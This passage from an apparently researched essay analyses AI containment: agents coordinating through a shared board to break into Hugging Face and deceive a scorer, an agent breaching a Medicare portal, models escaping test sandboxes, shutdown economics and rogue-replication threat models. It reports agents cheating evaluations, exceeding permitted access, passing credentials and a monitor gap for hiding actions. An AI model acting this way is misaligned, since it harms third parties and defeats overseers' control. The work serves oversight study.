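A few agents also took the decisive steps at Hugging Face. One found the exposed credentials and, the next day, the first way to extract private data. Another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to a single instance of its research model. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The remaining agents went on to copy private code from Hugging Face and take administrator control of OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory. They relied on access that the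 larger group had gained, but they didn't need hundreds of other active agents to use it.

However, nobody could have picked out these few agents in advance. If each agent had an independent 6% chance of ending up on the board, at least two of ten would do so about 12% of the time, and a single agent there would have nobody to talk to. The chance is much higher if all ten have impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 22% that no model had solved. If the agents on the board followed the same pattern, up to a quarter of agents with unsolved tasks joined it. At that upper rate, at least two of ten would join about three times in four.

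Ten well-funded agents with impossible tasks might therefore have found each other and broken in somewhere, though probably more slowly. They would probably have learned much less about the scorer, since they could not have spared many volunteers. Large numbers also helped the agents' discoveries outlast individual runs. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of Artifactory.

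### What else was unusual

About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. Both models ran without the usual filters. The research model was similar in size to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of its training took place in months when agents could use Artifactory to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that cheating had become more common during that training, and that improvised communication between agents had become more serious, sometimes because the training rewarded it.

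The 5% share doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was much less inclined to join, because the share also depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI launched and how large their budgets were. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the board. Training for persistence and cooperation was not strictly necessary for taking part, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol used the board too, and some of them broke into Hugging Face's servers or read private data with credentials that others had posted. But they joined a group made up mostly of the other model and might not have started one themselves.

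OpenAI reports that models taking ExploitGym can be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. If that holds up, OpenAI could run 100 times as many agents under those conditions before expecting the same number of attempts. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents in July, although Wijk and colleagues say the prompt clearly told them to use only the intended flaw.

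Finally, without Artifactory or some other channel between sandboxes, the 1,200 agents would have had to work separately. Many might still have tried to cheat, but they couldn't have passed on credentials, divided up the work or learned from the agents that gave up their runs.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other models away from their assigned goals. Each of these seems to have contributed, but the combination was less rare than "outlier" implies. OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since May, and AISI's agents did something similar on GitHub in July. Long budgets and impossible tasks are also common in AI research, because developers want to find out what their models can't yet do. The incident is therefore much better evidence about what can happen inside an AI company than about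 ordinary customers' agents.

### Cotra's comparison with an AI takeover

After the investigation, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the attack on Hugging Face felt like more than 50% of the way from the cases of *reward hacking* publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those cases, a single agent got a good score in a way its developer hadn't intended, for instance by editing the tests that checked its work. Cotra said the comparison was her own view and not necessarily that of METR or her fellow investigators.

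She was thinking of how many agents had cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their projects were, and how far they went to deceive the scorer. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and she expected models to be capable of this within about six months. The operation might then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could come to control the company, and perhaps gain hard power once governments and armed forces depended on the same AI systems.

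Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the first step, the hidden operation. One critic pointed out that most of the ways AI systems might seize power, such as releasing a biological weapon or taking over an army of robots, would not be available within six months. This doesn't contradict her forecast, but it does show how much has to happen between a hidden operation and a takeover. Her argument depends on people failing to notice or stop the agents at every later stage.

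Another critic doubted that the agents had gone "rogue", arguing that they were trying very hard to complete a task and that talking to each other and deceiving the scorer helped them do it. The agents' reasoning supports this. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people, and an agent that wants to pass a test has no obvious use for control of a company. A takeover by these particular agents is therefore hard to imagine, but that isn't very reassuring about later ones. A different task, or a belief that humans would do the scoring, might have given these agents a reason to hide from people too.

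Others thought the main lesson was that OpenAI's precautions were poor, and asked why it hadn't run the test on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. That would have prevented this attack. But the agents that companies want to use for research and programming need shared files and software, so most of them can't be completely isolated.

The 50% figure is also an impression, not a measurement. The agents moved quickly while nobody was resisting them, but they never had to keep their access against people who knew what they were doing. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some of those still running reported that their credentials no longer worked, or decided to wait. Cotra answers that future agents may hide better, in which case nobody would know to cut them off. In July, OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done, even though they had hardly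 tried to hide it from people.

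## How fast the copies work and what they can reach

OpenAI took a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A copy running nonstop for that week would have worked 168 hours, and at 50 times human speed it would have done about four years of full-time work. How much a set of copies can do before anyone reacts depends on how fast they work and what they can reach. A developer can change both without changing the weights.

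### Estimates of speed

Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed and Dean's figure of 50 times are both for future systems. Dean's figure corresponds to 500 words a second, assuming a person thinks at 10 words a second. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, as Epoch AI estimates, the same system would be about 80 times as fast as a person.

Existing models write quickly but don't work as quickly as that suggests. At 100 tokens a second, a copy writes about 12 times as fast as a person thinks, by Epoch AI's measure. But GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software work that takes a person an hour. Writing that many tokens at the same speed would take between 17 minutes and almost three hours, so GPT-5 could be over three times as fast as the person or about a third as fast. Anthropic's internal agents make roughly one decision every 80 seconds on average, which is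 not a superhuman pace either, although a single decision may cover a lot of work.

Better hardware can speed up an unchanged model. A copy's speed depends largely on how fast its chips can read the model's weights from memory, which they must do for every token. By Dean's figures, an H100 reads 3.6 trillion bytes a second, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, reads 21,000 trillion. But a WSE-3 holds only 44 billion bytes, so a company would need more than 100 of them, at $2 million to $3 million each, to hold the 10-trillion-weight model in Dean's example.

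### A thousand slow copies or twenty fast ones

Suppose a company can run either 1,000 copies at human speed or 20 copies at 50 times human speed. Either way, the copies do 1,000 hours of human work every hour. If the work is 1,000 separate jobs that would each take a human an hour, both groups finish in an hour, because each fast copy does 50 jobs one after another.

If the work is instead a single 40-hour job in which every step depends on the one before, a fast copy finishes it in 48 minutes. Slow copies need 40 hours, however many there are. Twenty fast copies can therefore replace 1,000 slow ones, but the reverse isn't always true.

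For containment, this matters when the job is something the guards want to stop. If the job takes *L* hours at human speed, and the guards need *T* hours from its start to notice and stop it, the copy finishes first if it works more than

*L*/*T*

times as fast as a person. With a 40-hour job, guards who need eight hours are too late for any copy that works more than five times as fast as a person. Guards who need one hour are too late only if the copy is more than 40 times as fast.

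AISI's staff took three days in July to notice what their agents were doing. Even a copy working at human speed could have finished a 40-hour job in that time by running around the clock. A copy's speed therefore matters most when its guards are quick to notice what it is doing.

The number of cases sent for investigation doesn't show how fast each copy works. If cases come in proportion to the work done, 20 fast copies produce as many a day as 1,000 copies working at one-fiftieth the speed. But in the time an investigator takes to open a case, a fast copy does 50 times as much further work as a slow one.

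### What the copies wait for

Amodei adds that the speed of the physical world, or of the software a system works with, may limit how fast it gets work done. If a tenth of the 40-hour job is waiting, a copy at 50 times human speed does the other 36 hours of work in 43 minutes but still spends four hours waiting. It finishes about 8.5 times as fast as a person, and by Amdahl's law no amount of extra speed would take it past ten times. If half the job is waiting, the limit is twice human speed.

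Amodei's essay imagines 50 million AI geniuses who can operate hundreds of times faster than people, yet it credits them with only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. He doesn't explain the lower figure, but it may reflect time spent waiting. If about a tenth of the work still had to happen at human speed, the AIs would be only about ten times faster overall.

Dean forecasts that AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for software, because they need chips to test their ideas. He expects the share of a leading company's computing power used for research experiments to grow from 4% in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027. The copies doing the research get only about 6%, because a larger share would leave too little for the experiments. He also expects extra copies to add less over time, so companies would shift somewhat towards fewer, faster copies in 2028.

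Copies also have to wait for people to respond. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models in AISI's test created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails. An agent can write such an email in seconds, but it can't make anyone reply. Identity checks, payments and contracts can also take days, which would slow a copy trying to set itself up outside its developer's control. Breaking into a server involves much less waiting, because servers usually respond in a fraction of a second.

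HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes Australian Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke as saying that the time between the detection of a security flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. His department wrote in an advisory that AI was cutting the time attacks take from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

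Burke's figures imply a drop of about 2,000-fold and the department's figures imply a much smaller one, so they probably measure different things. Neither set of figures separates the agents' speed from their skill or their number. If attackers can set an agent to work on every newly announced flaw, they will exploit more flaws soon after they are announced, even if each agent is slow. The department's advice is useful either way. It told government agencies to fix long-neglected security basics before attackers arrive, and said they didn't need the most advanced AI models to stay protected.

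### Context, affordances and permissions

A copy's speed also depends on what it may do without approval. If a person has to approve each of 100 steps and each approval takes five minutes, the job takes more than eight hours, even if the copy thinks 100 times as fast as a person. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, recommends keeping a person in the approval role and not giving agents broad or unrestricted access.

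Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, built a whole framework on such outside factors. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and they chose this approach because researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, or on how much of each would be too much. Governments and companies can limit what a system connects to without settling those questions. The framework has three parts:

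- **Deployment context** is the environment in which people use a system together with the job they give it. A system that transcribes archive documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps choose the army's targets.
- **Affordances** are the opportunities a system has to affect the world, such as an internet connection, an email account or the ability to run code. With access to the creation of cloud accounts and the management of credentials, a system could give itself more resources or privileges.
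- **Permissions** are what a system may do with those opportunities. For example, it may be able to open a social media site but only have permission to read posts there.

Under this framework, a developer should ask whether the task needs each affordance and grant only the permissions it requires, a rule security engineers call *least privilege*. Stix and colleagues recommend particular care where a malfunction would have severe effects and people would have little time to respond. They name infrastructure, military operations and AI research as likely examples.

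Their framework is a set of arguments that has not been tested experimentally, so it can't be used to measure how much risk each restriction removes. They also expect the restrictions to become harder to maintain, because a restricted system is less useful and future systems may find ways around the limits or persuade people to lift them. Cotra raised a similar worry after the Hugging Face attack. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she called focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle", since the agents will be much more capable in six months.

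The number of copies is not one of the three parts, so a million copies would get the same assessment as a single copy with the same job, tools and permissions. The assessment could differ only if the assessor also looked at how failures might spread between connected systems, which Stix and colleagues recommend.

### Changing the number and the access separately

The accountant who checks invoices with one copy and the company that runs a million agents differ in both number and access. Changing one at a time gives four cases:

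| | No network, and a person reads every answer | Network, passwords and permission to run code |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | At worst, a bad spreadsheet | Probably no trouble, but at worst one copy misuses everything its account can open |
| A million copies | Many bad spreadsheets, some of which people will trust | Some copies probably misbehave every day, perhaps several at once |

Anthropic's security tests had about one break-in per 23,500 runs, which gives a rough idea of the sizes in the right-hand column. At that rate, a single run has a 0.004% chance of a break-in, and a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins. Agents that check invoices would have a far lower rate, since Anthropic's models had been told to hack things and lacked the usual safeguards.

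The number of copies determines how often one misbehaves and how many do so at once, but the harm each can do depends on its access. If the company keeps all million copies but removes their network connection, passwords and permission to run code, none of them can break into anything. If it keeps the access and runs only one copy, break-ins become a million times rarer, but that copy could do as much damage as any one of the million.

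Removing access is therefore the more powerful measure, as long as it works. But in July, OpenAI meant its agents to have no internet connection, and they got one anyway. The more copies are looking for a gap, the more likely one is to find it, and the others can then use it too if the copies can communicate.

Copies that can only talk to people may also gain access through them. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. Leading AI systems have 700 million weekly users. If one in a million of them handed over a password in a given week (an invented rate), that would be 700 passwords.

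### When every copy uses somebody's account

A company's AI assistants may work through the accounts of the people they help, so that they can read the same files and send emails for them. Each assistant then has as much access as its user, and together the assistants can open everything that any of their users can.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each employee's account opens 1% of a company's systems, chosen at random. One assistant can then reach 1% of the systems, 100 assistants can reach about 63%, and 500 can reach over 99%. Real accounts overlap more, because people on the same team use the same files, so the total grows more slowly. But a few accounts are much more powerful than the rest. If 2 in every 1,000 employees are system administrators, 1,000 randomly chosen assistants have an 86% chance of including at least one that works for an administrator.

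The company could apply least privilege to every assistant, and together the assistants could still reach almost everything. This is mainly dangerous if they cooperate, or if one trigger makes many of them misbehave at once. Each assistant can use only its own user's account unless another passes it credentials, as one agent did for others in the attack on Hugging Face.

Running more copies of an AI system doesn't have to give it more access. A million copies that share one read-only account can reach no more files than a single copy using that account. A company can also give each assistant its own account with access only to what its current task needs, although this takes more work to set up and makes the assistant less convenient.

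### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government server in June 2026, apparently without help from other copies. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

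The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent ran into blocks and found a way around them.

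The agent discovered it could make the server follow instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or set up lasting access. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the website was an old, standalone system for aggregate statistics, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Stix and colleagues would probably call this a *deviation*, their term for an event that does limited harm and is easy to contain.

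People responded much more slowly than the agent had acted:

- By 12 August, almost two months after the break-in, OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of "billions" of test and training runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for security tips from the public.
- The agency's staff saw the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.
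- The prime minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email.

Albanese said that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the break-in. Nobody noticed it for weeks, so the agent's speed made no difference to the outcome. An attacker who took a month to do what the agent did in about an hour would still have finished well before OpenAI recorded the incident.

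The agent had no special credentials. It had access to the open internet and enough skill to find a flaw in an old website, and no safeguard stopped it from using the flaw. Such an agent can reach anything the public can reach online, so even limited formal access can be broad in practice. In its August advice, the Australian Signals Directorate warned organisations with online services that agents might find and exploit flaws "at speed and scale".

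### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Google

The six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems were also separate from one another. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, and that the three models behaved differently from one another once there were signs that their targets were real. All three had an internet connection they weren't supposed to have, so access alone can't explain the differences in their behavior.

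Google's Gemini did something similar in May 2026, when it got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news site BZH.life. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, but the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins happened in April.

Mistakes in setting up such tests are especially risky because testers try to make the targets realistic, and the more realistic they are, the harder it is for a model to tell when it has left the test. OpenAI says the networks in AISI's July test were designed to mimic real ones.

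### What single break-ins mean for the argument from numbers

In these cases, a single run was enough to break into a government server or a company, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep AI systems safe just by running few copies. If the aim is to prevent every break-in, even one copy of a skilled agent with an open internet connection may be too many.

But these few break-ins came from many runs. At the rate Anthropic found, a company that ran 100 such tests would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing one. OpenAI's "billions" are harder to interpret, because many of those runs may have had no internet connection. The rate among agents searching for hard-to-find government data could have been far higher than one in billions.

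The agent in the Medicare case was also far from uncontainable. It kept no foothold in the server, whereas Hugging Face had to lock out the hundreds of agents that attacked it in July. The Medicare break-in and the misconfigured tests are evidence that one copy with enough access can cause an incident, but they are little help in estimating how many copies would be too many for people to stop.

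## Whether a large number of copies can be shut down

Every copy needs a running chip, so people could in principle stop any number of copies by switching off the servers. Whether they can do this in practice depends on where the copies run. A company with a million copies in its own data centres has the passwords, the staff and the legal right to stop them all. If a million copies run from leaked weights on machines around the world, no single owner can stop them all, and somebody has to find them first.

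### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent searching for hard-to-find information during a training run got around a restriction meant to keep it off the internet and sent a public chatbot 18 requests for help. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company ended that training run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further.

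OpenAI could stop its copies, but not quickly. By its account, its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff began a review three minutes later, but they took another two and a half hours to end the run. An automatic cut-off that should have ended it sooner never triggered. The whole response took about 2.8 hours. In that time, a copy working more than about 14 times as fast as a person would have finished a harmful task that takes a person 40 hours. AISI had the opposite problem in July, when it took three days to notice and less than an hour to stop.

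The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that on 1 October the company resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and internal use of its most advanced models. The 11 days seem to count from 20 September, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so most of the copies were probably idle for less than 11 days. If OpenAI runs about as many internal agents as Anthropic's 30,000, it stopped tens of thousands of them.

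This is good evidence that a company can stop a large number of its own copies once it knows something is wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also running on OpenAI's machines, but OpenAI didn't know the attackers were its own. It may have missed other things too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

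The pause doesn't test Karnofsky's claim that a large population of copies would find a way to secure itself against shutdown. The September agent was trying to finish a search task, and OpenAI reported no resistance from the other copies it stopped.

### What stopping costs

OpenAI lost days of research to the pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company will not resume training the model involved, so the computing power spent on that run was also lost. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months and that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

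But these effects fell mostly on OpenAI itself. The models that restarted on 1 October were in training or in internal use, which suggests paying customers kept their access throughout. Stopping customers' copies could do much more harm. In one week of November 2026, technical failures halted air travel in the United States and disrupted some banking services at JPMorgan Chase. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems. If AI agents ran the same services, switching them off could cause similar disruption.

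Suppose stopping costs *S*, and failing to stop a real loss of control costs *D*. Stopping is then worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is real is higher than

*S*/*D*

In a hypothetical case, a company whose agents only do internal research might lose $10 million by stopping them for a day, while a real loss of control might do $10 billion of damage. The company should stop them if the chance of a real loss of control is at least 0.1%. If businesses all over the world depend on the agents and stopping them for a day costs $1 billion, the chance has to be at least 10%, and much of the damage may have happened by the time anyone is that sure.

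More copies could also do more damage. If *D* grows as fast as *S*, the threshold stays the same. But the company bears much of *S* itself, through lost sales and angry customers, while the damage would fall mostly on other people. The company is therefore likely to wait too long before shutting the copies down.

A company can shut down some of its AI use and leave the rest running. OpenAI's pause covered use "with tool-use", so a chatbot that only answers questions could have stayed on. A company could also stop one model, or take away one permission from every copy. Partial stops disrupt less work, so staff are more likely to use them before they know whether an alarm is real. They only work if the company knows which copies or permissions are the problem.

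### When the company won't stop

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes H.R. 9917, a U.S. bill that would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026.

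Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. If a system earns more than $7.3 billion a year, that fine would be smaller than the revenue lost by shutting it down. The bill also wouldn't have helped with the attack on Hugging Face in July, which began in a test with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing and systems that the developer doesn't offer to others. It would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, and that attack was over in less than a week.

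*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) calls the power grid "at best a weak backstop" against an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could quickly and lawfully cut the system's power. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. They would also have to find out where the system is running and deal with legal uncertainty. Cutting the grid connection might not stop the system either, because data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

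Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want a power cut for a moderately dangerous system on hardware they can identify. Copies at a single company fit that description fairly well, but the company can stop them much faster than an electricity supplier could. If the copies are spread over many sites, officials need more orders and may not know all the addresses. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Even who decides is unsettled. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

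### What happens if one copy escapes

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky accepts that the ability to switch off servers would hinder hostile AI systems. If their hostility were obvious, people could shut down or attack the few places that house most of the servers. He therefore expects such systems to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run, much as people planning a revolution avoid small, hopeless attacks on the government. His main claim is that people shouldn't count on any one way of stopping a large population of copies, including switching off servers.

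If people ran human-level AI on only a tiny share of the available chips, an escaped copy would find plenty of computing power to rent and few other AI systems competing for it. Karnofsky describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". On this view, limiting the number of copies makes an escape less likely but its consequences worse.

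AI chips in 2026 are in use, and demand for tokens appears to be outgrowing supply, so escaped copies would have to outbid paying customers for computing time. That limits how fast the copies could multiply, and their growth rate determines how many the authorities would have to remove.

Suppose an escaped population grows by a factor *g* every month if nobody interferes, and the authorities can remove *C* copies a month. The population shrinks only if it is smaller than

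*C* / (*g* − 1)

This is a containment limit for escaped copies. As with the limit for investigators, it disappears if the authorities' capacity grows in step with the number of copies. They then have to remove a large enough share each month, whatever the size of the population. If they can remove 1,000 copies a month, the limits are:

| Monthly growth without interference | Largest population that 1,000 removals a month can shrink | Share they must remove each month |
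|---|---|---|
| 10% | just under 10,000 | more than 9% |
| 50% | just under 2,000 | more than 33% |
| 100% | just under 1,000 | more than 50% |

If a single copy's population doubled every month, there would be about 1,000 copies after ten months. The authorities could easily shut them all down if they started within the first six months and knew there was something to look for. The calculation also assumes that each copy is as hard to find in a large population as in a small one. Copies in a large population may be easier to find, because more copies need more chips and money and leave more traces.

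### Estimates of how large a rogue population could become

METR described the whole process in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. A model first gets out of its developer's control, for example when someone steals its weights. The copies then earn money and spend it on computing power for more copies. If the authorities fail to shut them down, the population may become large enough to do serious harm. METR thought it could reach the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers, and found no decisive obstacle to this process.

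METR later shifted its focus from this scenario toward AI systems inside the companies that build them. There is a good case for this shift, because those companies have far more chips than an escaped population could easily rent, and their newest models are usually better than any that have leaked.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a 2025 story, gives figures for how rogue copies could spread. It branches off from the *AI 2027* scenario in mid-2026, when a developer publishes the weights of a model that can keep itself running without human help. Some people deliberately release copies, many of which start with money and instructions to earn more. About 100,000 rogue copies are running by November 2026. Early in 2027, a stronger model leaks and replaces most of them, and the total reaches about a million.

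In November, 70% of these copies only earn money, often for whoever set them loose. About 20% work for governments in cyberwarfare, and 3%, or about 3,000 copies, have destructive goals. Governments can't remove every copy without closing most data centres, which would cost too much. Instead, they go after the most harmful copies first, with help from the AI companies. This form of containment leaves other copies running, and by the definition used here it would fail only if nobody could stop the harmful ones.

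In a discussion of the story, its author said he doesn't expect more than a few million rogue copies because the leaked model, which is roughly as good as a person at many tasks, would be too large for more. The size of the weights makes this plausible. If a model has 10 trillion weights, as in Dean's example, and each takes up half a byte, the weights alone fill the memory of more than 60 H100 chips. Later copies can share those weights, so the hardest step is getting the first group of chips.

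A few million copies is also not many compared with the number that people run on purpose. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of token output, OpenAI alone was probably running about 2 million at any moment in 2025. But a rogue population doesn't have to outnumber other copies to do damage, especially if it concentrates on poorly defended targets. In the story, most attacks on infrastructure fail, and poorer countries suffer most from those that succeed.

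By the end of November 2026, the best-documented incidents still looked quite different from this. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on other people's servers, but the model that produced the commands stayed on OpenAI's chips. The story's numbers are therefore guesses about something nobody has observed.

### Tests of self-replication

*RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of its developer's systems, starting the model on new machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found that they did well on many parts of self-replication but posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, though models were improving fast.

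AISI later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, although it judged that the models were still unlikely to succeed in the real world. A model that succeeds on 60% of the tasks may still be a long way from replicating, because replication requires all four abilities. If it had an independent 60% chance at each, it would manage all four only 13% of the time. A model with no chance at one of them can't replicate, however well it does on the others.

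If each copy had a 13% chance of succeeding, ten independent copies would have about a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. But copies of one model may all fail at the same step, which would limit the advantage of running many of them.

The figures stop in 2025, and newer models have got further with some steps. While training was on hold in September, OpenAI had teams of its agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune reports that they escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting mistakes in OpenAI's setup and previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it found no easy way that agents could have reached the internet without its monitors detecting them.

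These agents were working on OpenAI's own network with its permission, and the exercise tested whether they could get out, not whether they could survive afterwards. It is strong evidence that a sandbox alone won't hold many skilled agents for long, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could keep itself running for months without its developer's chips. An attacker needs only one gap, but a population trying to survive is in a weaker position because any mistake may let people find it.

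### Defenders can run copies too

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it. They think people can keep control by limiting a system's power, even if they can't limit its capability, using familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted access. They also expect AI to strengthen defenders, and they want societies to invest in recovering from harm as well as preventing it.

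This argument applies well to an escaped copy, which keeps its skill but loses its power. It has no chips, money or legal standing until it gets them from somebody else. The argument applies less well to copies inside companies, because companies often want to give their agents more power to make them more useful. OpenAI's agents also reached the internet in July and September, even though OpenAI had tried to limit their access.

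Defenders have also used AI. Hugging Face relied on AI-based defences to detect the agents in its systems, and the agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandboxes did so to help the company close the gaps. If one defending copy finds a flaw in a program and the developer fixes it, the repair can protect everyone who installs it, even against a million attackers. Law-abiding users can also run far more copies than an escaped population could, because they have most of the chips.

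That advantage would disappear if the defenders' copies sided with the attackers, as they do in Karnofsky's scenario. The investigation of the July attack is mildly encouraging. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for it, with some mistakes, even though other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Current copies therefore seem useful for defence even when other copies of the same model have misbehaved. That might not be true of future models that are better at hiding their intentions, so defenders would do well to use several unrelated models.

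The more immediate problem is that people are slow to act on what the defending copies find. During its exercise, OpenAI discovered that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version at the time. Anyone using the latest official release remained exposed for months.

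Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, who wrote to the White House in November, believe defences are losing ground. They asked for faster work on defensive AI tools and strong security standards for autonomous agents. In October, government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. More AI copies working on defence would find more flaws like these. Until website owners can install the fixes faster, they will sometimes have to choose between leaving a service exposed and taking it offline.

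## How fast growth in deployment could make an unchanged model uncontainable

Copies that people deploy can multiply faster than escaped ones because nobody is trying to remove them. This growth can make a model uncontainable only if there is a limit to how many copies with its level of skill can be contained, and the number of copies reaches that limit before the people guarding them can raise it. If we assume a limit, we can calculate how soon deployment would reach it at growth rates AI companies have already achieved.

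### A hundredfold rise

Suppose people run *N* copies of a model today and the number grows by a factor *g* every year. It reaches a limit of *K* copies after

*t* = ln(*K*/*N*) / ln(*g*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. To see how the formula behaves, take a limit 100 times the present number. This is only an illustration, and the 100 is an invented figure.

Epoch AI gives two growth rates for OpenAI. The company's spending on computing power rose about 2.2-fold, from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, and at that rate would take about six years to grow a hundredfold. The number of messages ChatGPT handled each day rose 5.8-fold, from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, and at that rate would take about 2.6 years to grow a hundredfold.

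Neither spending nor the number of messages counts copies of one model. Spending understates the growth, since a dollar buys more computing power each year. The number of messages is a closer measure, but ChatGPT used several models to answer them, and most came from people who only read the reply.

Now suppose the company first gives the model ten times as much of its existing computing power, which could take days. The remaining tenfold rise takes about 3 years if the number of copies grows as fast as OpenAI's spending did, and about 1.3 years if it grows as fast as ChatGPT's messages did. In both cases, that is about half the time it would take without the reallocation.

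A mistake about the growth rate matters more than a mistake about the limit. If copies multiply fourfold a year, a limit ten times higher delays reaching it by only 1.7 years. If they multiply 2.2-fold a year instead, the wait is 1.8 times as long.

### Where the extra copies would come from

More chips are the most obvious source of growth in deployment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise in two years. The world's stock has grown more slowly, roughly tripling in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are each heading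 for another year of roughly fourfold growth.

An AI company can also gain chips quickly by renting them from another company. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, so this one contract added about a quarter to that total.

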